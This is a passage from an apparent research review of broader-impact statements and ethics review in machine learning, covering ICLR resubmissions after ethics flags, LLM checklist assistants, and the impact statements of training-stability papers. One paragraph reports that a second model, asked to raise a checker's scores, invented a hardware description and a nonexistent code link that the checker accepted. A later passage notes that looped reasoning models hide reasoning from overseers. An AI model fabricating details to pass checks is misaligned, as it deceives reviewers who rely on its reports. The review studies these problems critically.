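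### What authors change after an ethics flag

Surveys and interviews depend on what people choose to report. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, instead followed papers after reviewers had raised an ethics flag. They used papers from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes all submissions and their reviews, including rejected papers. NeurIPS and ICML release rejected papers only if the authors agree.

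Nishi and colleagues collected 47,893 ICLR submissions and 185,194 reviews from 2021 to 2026 and found flags on 2,498 submissions, or about 5%. The yearly number rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. Of the flagged papers, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. The researchers then searched a database of scholarly works for later versions, allowing for changed titles and co-authors. They kept the 601 best matches from 6,618 candidates, read each pair by hand, and confirmed 446 as resubmissions of the same project.

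For each pair, they found the ethical concern in the original review and compared the relevant parts of the two versions. They sorted the results into five categories. "Methods" covers data, models, evaluations and experimental design, while "procedures" covers matters such as consent, access to data, release and oversight.

| Change after the flag | Resubmissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No observable change related to the concern | 217 | 48.7% |
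| Mainly rhetorical: new wording on limitations, harms or claims | 153 | 34.3% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 12.8% |
| Primarily procedures | 14 | 3.1% |
| Primarily methods | 5 | 1.1% |

Authors left the methods and procedures in question unchanged in 370 cases (83%). In the other 76 (17%), they made changes such as removing identifying details, adding safety evaluations, obtaining consent or restricting the release of data.

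To find out why, Nishi and colleagues read the complete review histories of 25 cases. ICLR reviewers can still raise their scores while authors reply to them, and authors often answered ethical criticism at length during that period. They also often made partial concessions that are missing from the resubmitted paper. After a rejection, the original reviewers have no more influence, and a new panel may not notice the same problem. In most of the 25 cases, only one of the three to five reviewers had raised it. Nishi and colleagues don't count the dropped concessions, and they picked the cases for variety, so the frequency can't be stated more precisely than "often".

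The researchers invited authors from all 25 papers to an interview, and three accepted. One described the resubmission as mostly similar, with extra tables and metrics. Another had rewritten the introduction and cut the disputed part of the paper, and called peer review "an editorial process". The third had left the methods and results essentially unchanged and compared review to a coin flip. These interviews illustrate the pattern, but three volunteers are too few to show how common such attitudes are.

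The 83% figure could be too high or too low for several reasons. The most important is that the study can't detect projects that authors abandoned because of a flag, which would be the strongest effect a flag could have. The 446 resubmissions are only 24% of the 1,857 rejected or withdrawn papers. If authors had dropped a tenth of the remaining 1,411 over the ethical concern, counting those as changes would raise the share of projects that changed from 17% to 37%. No evidence supports a tenth in particular, but interviews by Do and colleagues show that researchers sometimes end projects over possible harm.

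However, some of the 76 changes may have had nothing to do with the flag, since authors revise methods for many reasons. The study also lacks a comparison with technical criticism. If authors who resubmit elsewhere ignore most technical objections as well, the result reflects peer review in general more than ethics. The corpus covers a single conference. Nishi and colleagues expect the same behaviour, though perhaps at a different rate, at NeurIPS and ICML because the review process is similar.

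The categories also suit some concerns better than others. Authors can remove personal data from a training set if a reviewer objects to it, but if the objection is that an optimizer could help people train harmful models, no obvious change to the method would remove the risk and keep the benefit. The authors could discuss the risk, but Nishi and colleagues would class that response as mainly rhetorical even if the reviewer had asked for nothing else. A response classed as mainly rhetorical may therefore do everything the reviewer asked when the paper is about training methods.

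### Language models as checkers and drafters

*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to improve checklist answers at NeurIPS 2024 with a language model. Authors could upload a paper before the deadline. For each of the 15 checklist questions, OpenAI's GPT-4 received the paper, the guidelines and the author's answer and justification, and returned comments and a score, which reviewers never saw.

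Authors made 234 submissions to the checklist assistant, and 63 people completed a survey both before and after using it. About 70% found it useful, and about 70% planned to revise their paper or checklist. Among the 52 who chose to describe problems, the most common complaints were inaccuracy (20) and excessive strictness (14). Five said the advice was good but they had no room left under the page limit. The assistant recommended improving between 8 and 13 of the 15 answers for every author, so its verdicts barely distinguished careful checklists from careless ones. On the question about the NeurIPS Code of Ethics, its scores varied as much between repeated runs on one paper as between different papers.

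Authors ran 40 papers through the assistant twice, which shows how they used its advice. They rewrote at least one justification in 39 of the 40 papers, and more than half of the rewritten justifications at least doubled in length. Far fewer authors changed an answer. Three switched from "not applicable" to "yes" on broader impacts, perhaps because they had added a discussion or noticed one already in the paper. The trial had no control group, and its users were volunteers who wanted this kind of help.

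Goldberg and colleagues also tested whether authors could deceive such a checker. They had a second model use the assistant's feedback to rewrite the justifications in up to three rounds, without changing the papers. Scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. The second model invented a hardware description and a web address for nonexistent code, and the assistant accepted both. A newer model than GPT-4 would probably make fewer mistakes, but a conference that used any such checker to enforce its rules would still give authors a reason to improve the justification instead of the paper.

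No one seems to have counted the impact statements that language models have drafted. One acknowledged case is *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* (2024), a paper on using language models to predict the harms of new technology. Its authors asked GPT-4 and a smaller model they had trained on harms reported in the news to list possible consequences of their own research. They wanted to find effects they had not thought of.

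The required statements in which authors disclose how they used AI offer a more worrying example. In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) found such disclosures in 64% of 19,525 submissions to ICLR 2026. Ninety-five submissions contained the same three-paragraph disclosure word for word, including a statement that the authors take full responsibility for their manuscript. Shared authors did not explain the repetition, and a detector classified the text as AI-generated. Mohapatra and Pruthi suspect that some authors write disclosures to satisfy the rule rather than to inform readers.

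Authors may be tempted to treat impact statements the same way, because the statements are short, compulsory at ICML and of little interest to reviewers. A language model can also write a different plausible paragraph for every paper, which a search for duplicates would miss. Length was never a good measure of engagement, and it is worse now that an author can produce 200 words on societal impact with almost no effort.

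Mohapatra and Pruthi nevertheless recommend a standard template for disclosures. Unlike ICML's standard sentence, the template has blanks for the tasks in which authors used AI and for how they checked the results, so a completed copy contains facts specific to that paper.

### Benefits and costs against the evidence

According to Prunkl and colleagues, supporters expect impact statements to help researchers anticipate harms early, enable them or others to act on those harms, make authors more reflective, and help the community learn where it agrees about risks.

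Reflection is the best-supported benefit of requiring impact statements. Some respondents to Abuhamad and Rheault's survey valued the requirement because it made them think about the effects of their work, and Do and colleagues' interviewees thought about consequences mainly when a rule made them. Ashurst and colleagues found some thorough statements among the many short ones. Researchers would probably reflect less without any requirement, though two hours at the end of a project is little time for reflection.

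The evidence on shared awareness is mixed. Ashurst and colleagues point out that a full collection of statements shows which issues authors widely recognise, such as privacy and fairness, which helps identify neglected ones. Individual researchers seem to benefit less. One of Do's interviewees looked through similar papers for documented harms and often found none. Two others discovered harmful effects after publication and had no practical way to add them to the paper. None of these studies tested whether statements helped policymakers or companies learn of a risk sooner.

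The two hours that authors reported spending on a statement is little compared with the months that go into a paper. This does not support critics' complaints about the burden, at least for statements of the usual quality. A well-researched statement would take much longer, and Prunkl and colleagues expect authors under deadline pressure to spend that time on the paper itself.

The criticism that statements come too late is stronger, because by submission authors have chosen the problem, collected the data and run most of the experiments. Barnett and colleagues propose making statements due with the abstract, but that is only a week before the paper and would hardly help. Nishi and colleagues want conferences to review ethical questions before the full paper is submitted, while authors can still change the design. Stanford University has gone further since 2020 by requiring researchers to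 complete a review before they receive certain research funds. An early review would suit training methods reasonably well, because researchers who develop a method to make larger runs possible usually have that aim from the start.

The evidence also supports the complaint about incentives. Most surveyed authors thought their statement counted for nothing, and authors tracked at ICLR made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores. Prunkl and colleagues suggest prizes for good statements and encouragement to cite them. These would reward good writing, which authors can now get from a language model. Nishi and colleagues propose that authors who resubmit a paper should disclose earlier ethics flags in confidence and explain whether they changed the research or dispute the concern, so that an independent reviewer can check. That would make it harder to drop a concession after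 a rejection, but would affect only the small share of papers that reviewers flag.

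## Does theoretical or controlled work carry no significant risk? The arguments tested

Authors who see nothing to discuss usually give a brief reason, for example that the work is theoretical, foundational or small in scale. These reasons draw on at least five different arguments, which authors often conflate.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| No application | The work is theoretical or foundational. Research without an application cannot hurt anyone. | There is no impact to discuss. |
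| Later choices | Harm would require somebody else to build or misuse a system. People answer only for their own choices. | The harm is not the authors' business. |
| Too general | The method could serve any model, good or bad. No single harm is closely tied to it. | The authors need not name one. |
| No new capability | People can already do what the method does. A paper that adds no ability changes nothing. | Publishing it makes no difference. |
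| Small and unreleased | The experiments were small or controlled. The authors released nothing dangerous. | The work poses no risk. |

Each argument is sound for some papers. Whether it justifies omitting the impact statement or only keeping it short depends on what the authors mean by "no risk".

### Three meanings of "no harm"

"No direct harm" means that neither the research nor the ordinary use of its result hurts anyone, so that harm would take a further step by someone else. "No foreseeable harm" means that a competent person who thought about it could not name a plausible route from the result to harm. "No marginal effect" means that the world would contain just as much harm if the paper had never appeared. In symbols, the marginal effect is

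E[harm | published] − E[harm | not published],

where E stands for the expected amount, and the claim is that the difference is about zero.

An optimizer that cuts the cost of training by a fifth harms nobody directly, but some of the people who save money with it will foreseeably be fraudsters. Whether they commit more fraud as a result depends on whether the cost of training was holding them back. The three claims can also diverge in the opposite direction, because attack code for a popular program is directly harmful, but republishing it changes little if every criminal already has it.

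Authors can move from a weaker claim to a stronger one within a single paper. Dupuis, Shariatian and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models*, study the theory of a type of network behind many image generators. In their broader-impact statement, they write that the research is theoretical and "raises no direct societal or ethical concerns". In the paper's checklist, they drop the word "direct" and write that because the work is "mostly theoretical", they have no "societal or ethical concern associated to it". On the next question, about safeguards, they add that they see no "risk of misuse of any part of our work". The first claim is almost certainly true, but the last is much stronger, and the only support they give for it is that the work is theoretical.

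The question probably matters little for the paper by Dupuis and colleagues, who prove limits on how far a generator's output can stray from the real distribution of images. In experiments on pictures of butterflies and flowers, they find that the size of the adjustments late in training tracks the gap between the model's error on its training data and on new data. This might help someone choose better settings for an image generator, a modest and remote effect. They could have said so in one sentence about as long as the one they wrote.

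### Work without an application

Kashyap, Murti and colleagues (2025), in *ModHiFi*, answered "no" to the NeurIPS checklist question on whether they discuss societal impacts, because "this is foundational research and not tied to any particular applications". Their method alters a trained network without access to its original training data. Users can remove the parts that contribute least, which makes the network faster, or make it forget a category it has learned to recognise. The abstract reports an 11% speedup over the best earlier method on a standard set of image classifiers, and the introduction gives running networks on limited hardware as a motivation.

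Kashyap and colleagues built their method for use and describe the problem it solves, even though they are right that they have no particular application in view. Only a paper with no application at all would have no impact to discuss. They could have asked, for instance, whether someone might use their forgetting procedure to remove behaviour that a developer had built into an openly available model for safety. The answer may well be no, since they tested forgetting only on image classifiers. But the question is specific to this method, and the exemption for generic optimizers does not cover it.

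Mathematical work isn't automatically exempt either. Rogaway (2015) made this case in *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work*, two years after Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance. Rogaway complained that most fellow cryptographers saw their field as a politically neutral set of puzzles, and answered "Absolutely not" to the suggestion that it might be relatively apolitical because it is so mathematical. Scientists practise what Rogaway called "implicit politics" whenever their technical work shifts power between people as a by-product, even if they never take a public position.

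The comparison with training methods holds only in part. A cryptographic scheme determines fairly directly who can read a message, whereas a theorem about optimizers shifts power only by changing the cost of training, and only if somebody turns it into a working method. In both cases, though, equations can have practical effects as large as those of a finished product. The lack of an application justifies saying nothing about impact when neither the authors nor their colleagues know of a route from the result to practice. Once a paper reports a speedup or advises engineers, the lack of an application justifies at most keeping the statement short, and the statement should still describe the route.

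One way to check is to see whether the authors claim benefits. Xu, Liu and Sutherland (2026), in *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing*, improve a kind of statistical test that researchers can consult after every new observation without raising the rate of false alarms. They give the example of researchers who find nothing in a drug trial with 100 participants and try again with 200, which undermines an ordinary test's guarantee. In their checklist, they answer "no" on broader impacts. They note that the introduction mentions one benefit, less "p-hacking" (repeating an analysis until the result looks significant), and add, "We did not address any negative societal impacts."

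They give no reason, though NeurIPS asks for one. But they don't claim there are no negative impacts, which makes their answer more accurate than many longer ones. If they had argued that statistical theory is too far from practice to have consequences, their own drug trial would have been a counterexample.

### From infinitely wide networks to GPT-3

Maximal update parametrization (µP) is a good test of the idea that theoretical work stays theoretical. It began as an analysis of infinitely wide networks, which nobody can build, and became a way to choose settings for very large language models.

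Before training starts, engineers have to choose settings called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate. They can try many values on a small network and keep the best. However, on a network with billions of parameters (its adjustable values), one trial can take as much computing as the final run. Tuning a small network and copying its settings to the large one would take much less computing, but under the usual conventions the best learning rate changes as the network gets wider.

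A little arithmetic shows why. Inside a layer, each output is a weighted sum of n inputs:

h = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

In one step of training with Adam, the most common optimizer for language models, each weight moves by roughly the learning rate η. These movements tend to line up with the inputs, so their effects add up and h changes by an amount proportional to η × n. If the layer becomes ten times wider, the same learning rate changes h about ten times as much, so a rate that worked well in the small network can ruin the training of the large one. Setting η = c/n, with a constant c found on the small network, keeps the change about the same at every width.

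µP is a complete set of such rules for the initial values and learning rates of the different kinds of layer. Its inventors derived it by letting n go to infinity and asking which rules keep the changes from either vanishing or exploding. According to Microsoft's *µTransfer*, a blog post by the researchers, they had shown in an earlier paper that µP is the only choice that allows the maximum amount of learning in this limit.

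Yang, Hu and colleagues, five at Microsoft and five at OpenAI, ran the practical test in 2021 in *Tensor Programs V*. They tuned the settings on a model with 40 million parameters and used them to train one with 6.7 billion, about 168 times as many. The large model did better than the published results for the GPT-3 model of the same size. According to the abstract, tuning cost 7% as much as pretraining, the main training run.

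If the computation per word of training text grows in proportion to the number of parameters, 7% of the computation for one full-size training run is enough for about 12 complete runs of the small model on the same text, or for many more short ones. The percentage depends heavily on the difference in size between the two models. For BERT-large, an older language model with 350 million parameters, the researchers tuned a model with 13 million, and the tuning took as much computation as training BERT-large once.

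The abstract mentions no consequences for society, which is normal for an abstract. In the blog post, the researchers were more open about the method's purpose and advertised faster scaling as its benefit. They wrote that the method "can accelerate research on enormous neural networks", such as GPT-3 and possibly larger successors, and they credited their "fundamental research" with making it possible to tune networks "too expensive to train more than once". They also released a software package so that others could use the method.

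This is one success, picked with hindsight, so it can't show how often theory of this kind reaches practice. The comparison with another team's published results doesn't isolate the effect of tuning, because the two models may differ in other ways. Showing that tuning took little compute also doesn't establish that anyone trained a larger or more harmful model as a result. But the case does refute the general rule that analysis of idealised networks has no bearing on real training runs. An author might have written in good faith in the earlier, purely theoretical paper that no application was in sight, but that would have been false by the next paper in the series.

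### Harm that depends on other people's choices

Almost every harm from published research depends on a later decision by somebody else. This is as true of face recognition and code for breaking into computers as it is of optimizers. If it justified silence about the risks of optimizers, it would also justify silence about the risks of the other two, so the argument is too broad.

A technique can indeed do good or harm. Rosenbloom, in *Cryptography and Collective Power*, describes how cryptography has both helped and hindered grassroots organisers. But researchers can be uncertain about what users will do and still have some idea. Rogaway accepts that it can be "impossible to foresee" whether a line of work will serve good or bad ends, and still expects scientists to investigate, think, and then decide what to work on.

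The philosopher Heather Douglas sets limits on such a duty in *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), which criticises the view that scientists should keep social and ethical values out of their scientific judgments. Part of her argument is that scientists have the same basic duty as everyone else not to be reckless, by knowingly running an unreasonable risk, or negligent, by overlooking a risk they should have noticed. She judges them by what a competent colleague could have foreseen, so she does not blame them for uses that nobody could have predicted. She also allows them to share the burden with others, such as an oversight body, though they lose some independence by doing so.

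That last condition matters for training methods. A conference could reasonably relieve authors of the task if it gave it to someone else, but NeurIPS and ICML have relieved them without doing so. Ethics reviewers see only flagged papers, and ICML has no flag for this kind of risk.

Authors are therefore never justified in saying nothing about a method's impact solely because it depends on later choices, but that dependence does help them decide what to write. For a method that prevents failed training runs, the important choice is whether a developer keeps the savings or spends them on a larger model. Authors can name that choice in a sentence without predicting what any particular company will do.

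### No new capability

If a method really has no marginal effect, there is little to warn about. So "no new capability" is potentially the strongest of the five arguments, but it is also the one that most needs evidence.

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) rely on this argument in an unusually candid statement in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*. A looped model passes its data through the same layers several times before it produces the next word, so it can do extra reasoning internally instead of writing the steps out as text. Blayney and colleagues call their paper's potential for harm "minor" because they only try to understand existing models and introduce "no new models or techniques", and in the checklist they call its impacts "negligible". But they warn that their field has "a clear negative outcome that must be avoided": as reasoning moves out of readable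 text, people lose the ability to follow and control it. They want more research on this before anyone deploys such systems at scale.

Their claim about the paper is narrower than it looks. They did study models that others had already released, and most of the analysis takes less than 12 hours on a single graphics processor. But they also promise "practical guidance for looped language model design" in the abstract, and they deliver some. In one experiment they trained small looped models in which a single number, ρ, controls how much of the internal state carries over from one pass to the next. They trained with at most 16 passes and tested with up to 128. At ρ = 0.25 the models stayed stable well beyond the range they had seen in training. At ρ = 1 the internal values kept growing and predictions got worse. An engineer who wants a looped model to think for longer can use that result. (Stability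 here refers to a model's repeated passes, not to loss spikes in training.)

The same work might also reduce the danger. Blayney and colleagues translated the internal state after each layer into the answer the model would have given at that point, which is a first step towards reading reasoning that never appears as text. So the marginal effect of their paper could be positive or negative, and is probably small either way. They may be right to call it "negligible", but the reason they give, that they introduced no new technique, does not establish this.

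A paper that makes nothing newly possible can still make an existing ability cheaper, bring it forward by several months, or put it within reach of people who lacked the skill. For a training method, the effect depends partly on how its results compare with those of the best method already in public use. A claim of no marginal effect is credible if the advantage is tiny or if several groups are about to publish the same idea. Without any comparison, a claim of no new capability is unsupported. Authors usually already have results that show the size of the advantage, and they could cite them in one sentence for readers to check.

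### Small experiments and unreleased models

A small experiment limits what can go wrong while it runs, and withholding the trained model limits what other people can do with that model. Neither limits what they can do with the idea, which they can take from the paper.

This is a serious gap for research on training methods, since small experiments are often run to learn about large models. In the extreme case of µP, experiments on 40 million parameters were useful because their results carried over to 6.7 billion. Authors who expect their findings to hold at larger scale can't also cite the small scale as proof of safety. The argument is better when they doubt that the findings will carry over, and it helps if they say so.

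The checklist may encourage the confusion. Its question on safeguards covers the release of risky models and data, and "not applicable" is often the right answer. Kashyap and colleagues gave it because they "do not release generative models or data", which is accurate, although they did publish their code. Dupuis and colleagues also published code, but went beyond the question and ruled out misuse of any part of their work. An honest "not applicable" justifies silence only about the risks of the released files. If the method itself is meant to work at scale, the authors still need a sentence about that.

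### Methods too general to single out a harm

The exemption for generic optimizers rests mainly on this argument, and there is a good case for it. Speculating about a general method is easy and could go on indefinitely. A better optimizer could help people train models that write phishing emails, design drugs, fake videos or forecast floods, and its inventors know no more about most of these uses than anyone else. If NeurIPS required a warning, authors would copy a stock sentence from paper to paper. Readers would learn to skip it, and might then miss the rare warning that mattered. The general link between better training and more capable models is also already well known, so authors don't need to point it out.

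Hecht and colleagues reply that authors speculate just as freely about benefits. That is a fair criticism of authors who promise cheaper medical AI but decline to guess about harm. It is weaker against a paper that claims only faster training.

A better objection is that many small contributions can add up to a large effect. As an invented example, if 50 papers each cut the compute needed for a given result by 2%, and the savings multiply, the compute needed falls to 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36% of the original amount. The same budget could then produce about 2.7 times as many such results, yet each of the 50 groups could truthfully write that its own contribution was minor. The real total would probably be smaller, because different methods often fix the same problem and their savings overlap. But a rule applied to each paper separately would miss the combined effect, whatever its size.

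This objection doesn't show that the total is harmful, since the benefits of cheaper training add up in the same way. Nor does it show that each of the 50 papers should mention fake videos. To judge the combined effect, somebody has to add up the contributions, which requires authors to report them in comparable terms: how much compute the method saved, at what model size, and against which alternative. Generality is thus a good reason to leave out lists of possible misuses, but a poor reason to leave out the two sentences it would take to state the size of the gain and that the authors expect people to use the method for larger models.

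### What a standard sentence tells a reader

The point about copied warnings can be made precise with Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence. Here the hypothesis, R, is that a paper's method would noticeably speed up the training of harmful models. The evidence, S, is that the paper contains ICML's standard sentence. The rule is

P(R | S) = P(S | R) P(R) / [P(S | R) P(R) + P(S | not R) P(not R)].

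Nobody has measured these quantities, so the numbers that follow are invented. Assume that 5% of papers are risky in this sense, and that the standard sentence appears in 80% of the risky papers and 90% of the harmless ones. In a batch of 1,000 papers, that gives:

| | Standard sentence | Other statement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless | 855 | 95 | 950 |
| Total | 895 | 105 | 1,000 |

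Of the 895 papers with the standard sentence, 40 are risky, or 4.5%. A reader would have put the risk at 5% before reading the sentence, so it barely changes the estimate. The closer the ratio between the two rates of use, 80% and 90%, is to one, the less the reader learns from the sentence, however sincere each author was.

The same calculation supports the defenders of the exemption. If every paper on optimizers had to carry the same warning about deepfakes, both rates would be 100%, and reading the warning would not change the probability. The same is true of a standard denial if every paper includes it.

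A statement becomes informative when it would be false in a harmless paper. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60% of the risky papers and only 6% of the harmless ones include a sentence saying that the method allowed stable training of a model several times larger on the same hardware. In the batch of 1,000, that makes 30 risky papers and 57 harmless ones, so a paper with the sentence has about a 34% chance of being risky, compared with 5% for the whole batch. Most papers with the sentence would still be harmless, but a reviewer with limited time could check them first.

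That advantage might not last. If reviewers began to flag every paper with a frank sentence about scale, researchers with risky papers would have a reason to go back to the standard sentence.

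## What papers on training stability say about their own impact

Researchers who propose a way to make training more stable rarely use their own measurements when discussing its effects on society. They mostly describe stable training as a way to reduce waste, and they differ on whether easier training also helps people with harmful aims.

### AdaGC: fewer failed runs and no new harm

*AdaGC* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), written by eight researchers, six of them at the Chinese company Baidu, tackles loss spikes through the gradient. The gradient is the list of numbers that determines which way the optimizer moves each parameter. Bad data, a faulty chip or rounding errors can produce an abnormally large gradient, which disrupts the model's training and distorts the averages that the optimizer keeps for later steps. Engineers usually guard against this by clipping, which scales the whole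 model's gradient down to a fixed length whenever it exceeds that length. But a single limit can miss a spike in one part of the model, and it becomes too high as gradients shrink during training.

AdaGC gives each tensor, or block of parameters, a limit that follows its own history. If g is the length of the tensor's new gradient and γ is the running average of earlier lengths, the method multiplies the gradient by

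min(1, λγ / g).

Wang and colleagues set λ to 1.04, so a gradient can exceed its recent average by at most 4%.

They trained language models with 1.3 to 10 billion parameters and counted spikes, meaning steps at which the loss was at least ten standard deviations from the average of the previous 1,000 steps. With ordinary clipping, a 7-billion-parameter model had three spikes in 9,000 steps, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model had 54 in 19,000. With AdaGC, the larger model had none and the smaller had one.

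The finished models improved less than the headline figure suggests. On the largest model, AdaGC beat ordinary clipping by 2.48 points on a set of tests after 350 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), when both methods used a setting that makes spikes more likely. After a trillion tokens, the lead was 0.35 points. AdaGC also cut processor time per run by 0.3% to 4.5%, which Wang and colleagues attribute to less communication between processors. They did not measure how many failed runs it prevents.

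In their impact statement, they nevertheless list fewer "failed runs" and less "wasted computational resources" as the main benefit. They point out that they release no data set or application, and they expect no direct negative impacts "beyond those generally associated with large-scale model pretraining".

The claim about direct harm is correct, but the comparison takes the amount of pretraining as fixed. One paragraph earlier in the paper, Wang and colleagues hope that AdaGC will help people train large models more efficiently. If more efficient pretraining leads to more pretraining, its general harms grow too, and AdaGC contributes to them. Judging by the processor times, it would contribute little. Cutting processor time by 4.5% allows about 4.7% more training on the same hardware, although this leaves out any restarts that AdaGC avoids, which could matter more in a long training run.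 Wang and colleagues could have argued from their own results that AdaGC's marginal effect is small, which would have been a better defence than the one they gave.

### The Fully Looped Transformer: a lower barrier to misuse

*Simply Stabilizing the Loop via Fully Looped Transformer* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest warning about stability. Looped models, which reuse their layers in several passes, often break down in training as the number of passes grows. In the usual design, the result of each pass goes only to the first layer of the next pass. Fu and colleagues send the result to every layer through the attention mechanism (the part of the network that determines which earlier words matter), which limits how much the result can amplify the signal.

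They trained models with 127 million and 318 million parameters and measured prediction error and accuracy on language tests. With nine passes, the larger model collapsed under the usual design and averaged 24.9% on five tests, compared with 43.4% under the new design. However, an older fix, which adds the original input again at each pass, reached 43.2% with only three passes. At this size, the new design makes deep looping reliable but barely improves on the accuracy that was already possible.

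In an appendix on broader impacts, Fu and colleagues write that more stable models "may lower the barrier to training capable generative systems", which people could misuse for spam or misinformation. They also warn that extra passes use more energy. They recommend that anyone who builds on the design report compute and energy costs, and they report using eight GPUs for at most five days per model.

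Fu and colleagues warned about misuse after training models of at most 318 million parameters, while the AdaGC team foresaw no new impacts after training a model of 10 billion. Two papers can't establish a pattern, but larger models evidently don't always come with stronger warnings.

### Stable output and stable internal states

Meng, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Stability as a Liability*, argue that stable training can hide a loss of quality. They trained models with 1 to 3 billion parameters using a feedback mechanism that steadies the statistics of the model's output, and measured the share of common words in that output. Without the mechanism, the share was 22–28%. A weak version raised it to 56–68%, and a stronger one to 100%, while the training loss kept falling smoothly.

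Meng and colleagues also offer a theorem that stable training leads to collapse, but their definition of collapse is too broad to support the title. They count a model as collapsed if it puts nearly all probability on the sequences in its training data, which are few compared with all possible sequences. By this definition, a model that reproduced the full variety of its training data would have collapsed. The experiments are also inconclusive, because they use a feedback mechanism that Meng and colleagues designed, which differs from the clipping and normalization engineers normally use.

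Meng and colleagues write in their impact statement that the findings can guide "balanced training frameworks" and that the research poses no direct ethical risks. They do not mention scaling. If they are right about stability, a developer could trust a smooth loss curve and release a poor model. They come close to naming this risk when they ask that future models keep their diversity and reliability.

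*ControlJEPA* concerns a third kind of stability. As a language model reads a text, its internal state after each token is a point in a space with many dimensions, and the points form a path. Nguyen, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *ControlJEPA*, add a penalty when this path strays from a straight line between two chosen points. Let V be the squared distance from the line divided by the squared length between the two points. The penalty applies when

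V at the next step > γV + τ,

where γ is a number below one and τ allows some slack. They used the penalty in fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, on models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. On school mathematics and on one set of factual questions, accuracy rose by about ten percentage points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. None of this is about loss spikes, and the ordinary training loss looks much the same with and without the penalty.

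Nguyen and colleagues call their work "primarily methodological and theoretical" and its societal impact "indirect", but they write that better performance from less data may "amplify broader risks associated with capable generative systems", including misinformation and overreliance. They also caution that a guarantee about the geometry of internal states does not guarantee safe or truthful behaviour. This warning is specific to their paper, since readers could easily confuse the two when a method has "control" in its name and a stability theorem behind it. Their checklist reproduces the NeurIPS exemption for generic optimizers, so they probably wrote more than they had to.

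### Twenty more statements

A few full-text searches of the preprint server arXiv for impact statements and checklist answers found 20 more statements from 2024 to 2026. The searches covered papers on training stability, gradient clipping, normalization, optimizers and low-precision training, which stores numbers with fewer digits to save time and memory. They were far from exhaustive and were more likely to find papers that contain a statement, so the counts below don't measure how common each kind of statement is.

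Together with the four papers above, this makes 24. Sixteen deal with optimizers, numerical precision or training behaviour, although some of these only analyse training and offer no stability gain. The other eight, including *ControlJEPA*, cover related topics such as faster pretraining and serve as a comparison. The grouping is based only on the wording of each paper's impact statement or checklist answer.

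| What authors write | Training papers | Neighbouring topics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discussion: the standard sentence, a bare denial or an answer to a different question | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Benefits only | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Nothing beyond existing or general risks | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Faster, cheaper or easier training as a risk | 4 | 2 | 6 |

Three of the papers do not discuss their impact. *On the Last-Iterate Convergence of Clipped Gradient Methods* (2026) is a mathematical study of clipping, and *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism* (2025) examines what the attention mechanism loses when it rescales its weights. Both justify their checklist answer with the sentence "There is no societal impact of the work performed," which only repeats NeurIPS's definition of "not applicable" and gives no reason. *Unraveling the Gradient Descent Dynamics of Transformers* (2024), an analysis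 of how transformers learn, shortens it to "There is no societal impact".

*Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (2024) studies a common technique that pulls parameters towards zero during training. Its authors answer a different question, with the justification that the paper shows "the importance of choosing a proper weight decay while training transformer". This is practical advice for people who train language models, which is a reason to think the work does have consequences.

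*Attention's forward pass and Frank-Wolfe* (2025), a theoretical paper on attention, uses ICML's standard sentence word for word. *LASER* (2024) uses a revised version. It presents a change to the attention mechanism that lets larger gradients flow back through the network, tests it on models with up to 2.2 billion parameters, and reports gains on text, speech and images. *LASER* adds the word "positive" to ICML's neutral reference to potential consequences, acknowledging "many positive potential societal consequences" without highlighting any of them or supporting the claim that they are good.

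All six papers have a statement, because the searches were unlikely to find a paper without one. *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025), which is not among the six, may be such a paper. It goes straight from the acknowledgements to the references, with no impact statement between them, where an ICML paper would have one.

Some impact statements mention only benefits. *Enhancing LLM Training via Spectral Clipping* (2026) clips singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs. It lists two benefits, a smaller environmental footprint and "lowering the hardware barrier for research participation". This group also includes the statement by Meng and colleagues and the one in *MicroAdam* (2024), which introduces a version of the Adam optimizer that needs less memory for fine-tuning. Two papers on neighbouring topics belong to the group as well. *DORA* (2026) presents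 a system that speeds up reinforcement learning for language models by a factor of up to 2.12, and *Efficient Stagewise Pretraining via Progressive Subnetworks* (2024) trains parts of a network in stages to save time.

Two papers see no risks beyond existing ones. *GradientStabilizer* (2025) has the same aim as AdaGC but controls gradient size without a threshold, and it reports tests on language models, forecasting and reinforcement learning. It foresees no direct negative consequences "specific to this method" but acknowledges the "general dual-use nature" of better deep learning. *GradPower* (2025), which transforms gradients to speed up pretraining, finds no immediate harm that needs attention "beyond standard responsible use".

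*Focus and Dilution* (2026), a theoretical account of how attention develops during training, has a better statement than most because it identifies how the theory could affect practice. It foresees no direct negative consequences but acknowledges that a better understanding "may inform future model design and training practices".

The last three papers in the group cover related topics. *First Attentions Last* (2025) rearranges attention to make training more efficient. It answers "no" on broader impacts, saying the impacts are "no different from that of existing language models". *Stacking Your Transformers* (2024) grows a large model by stacking copies of a smaller one's layers, and mentions misuse as a "common drawback" of language models. *Train at Moving Edge* (2026) selects training questions for reasoning models to save compute, and its checklist refers to "general risks associated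 with stronger LLM capabilities".

Two 2025 papers describe both a benefit and a risk of making training easier. *Memory-Efficient LLM Pretraining via Minimalist Optimizer Design* simplifies an optimizer to save memory, and notes that "the barrier to training larger models can be lowered". *TetraJet-v2* trains language models with four-bit numbers and suppresses the oscillations and outliers that come with such coarse rounding. It praises the lower costs but warns that greater efficiency may "lower the barrier to developing and deploying powerful language models", including for automated misinformation and spam.

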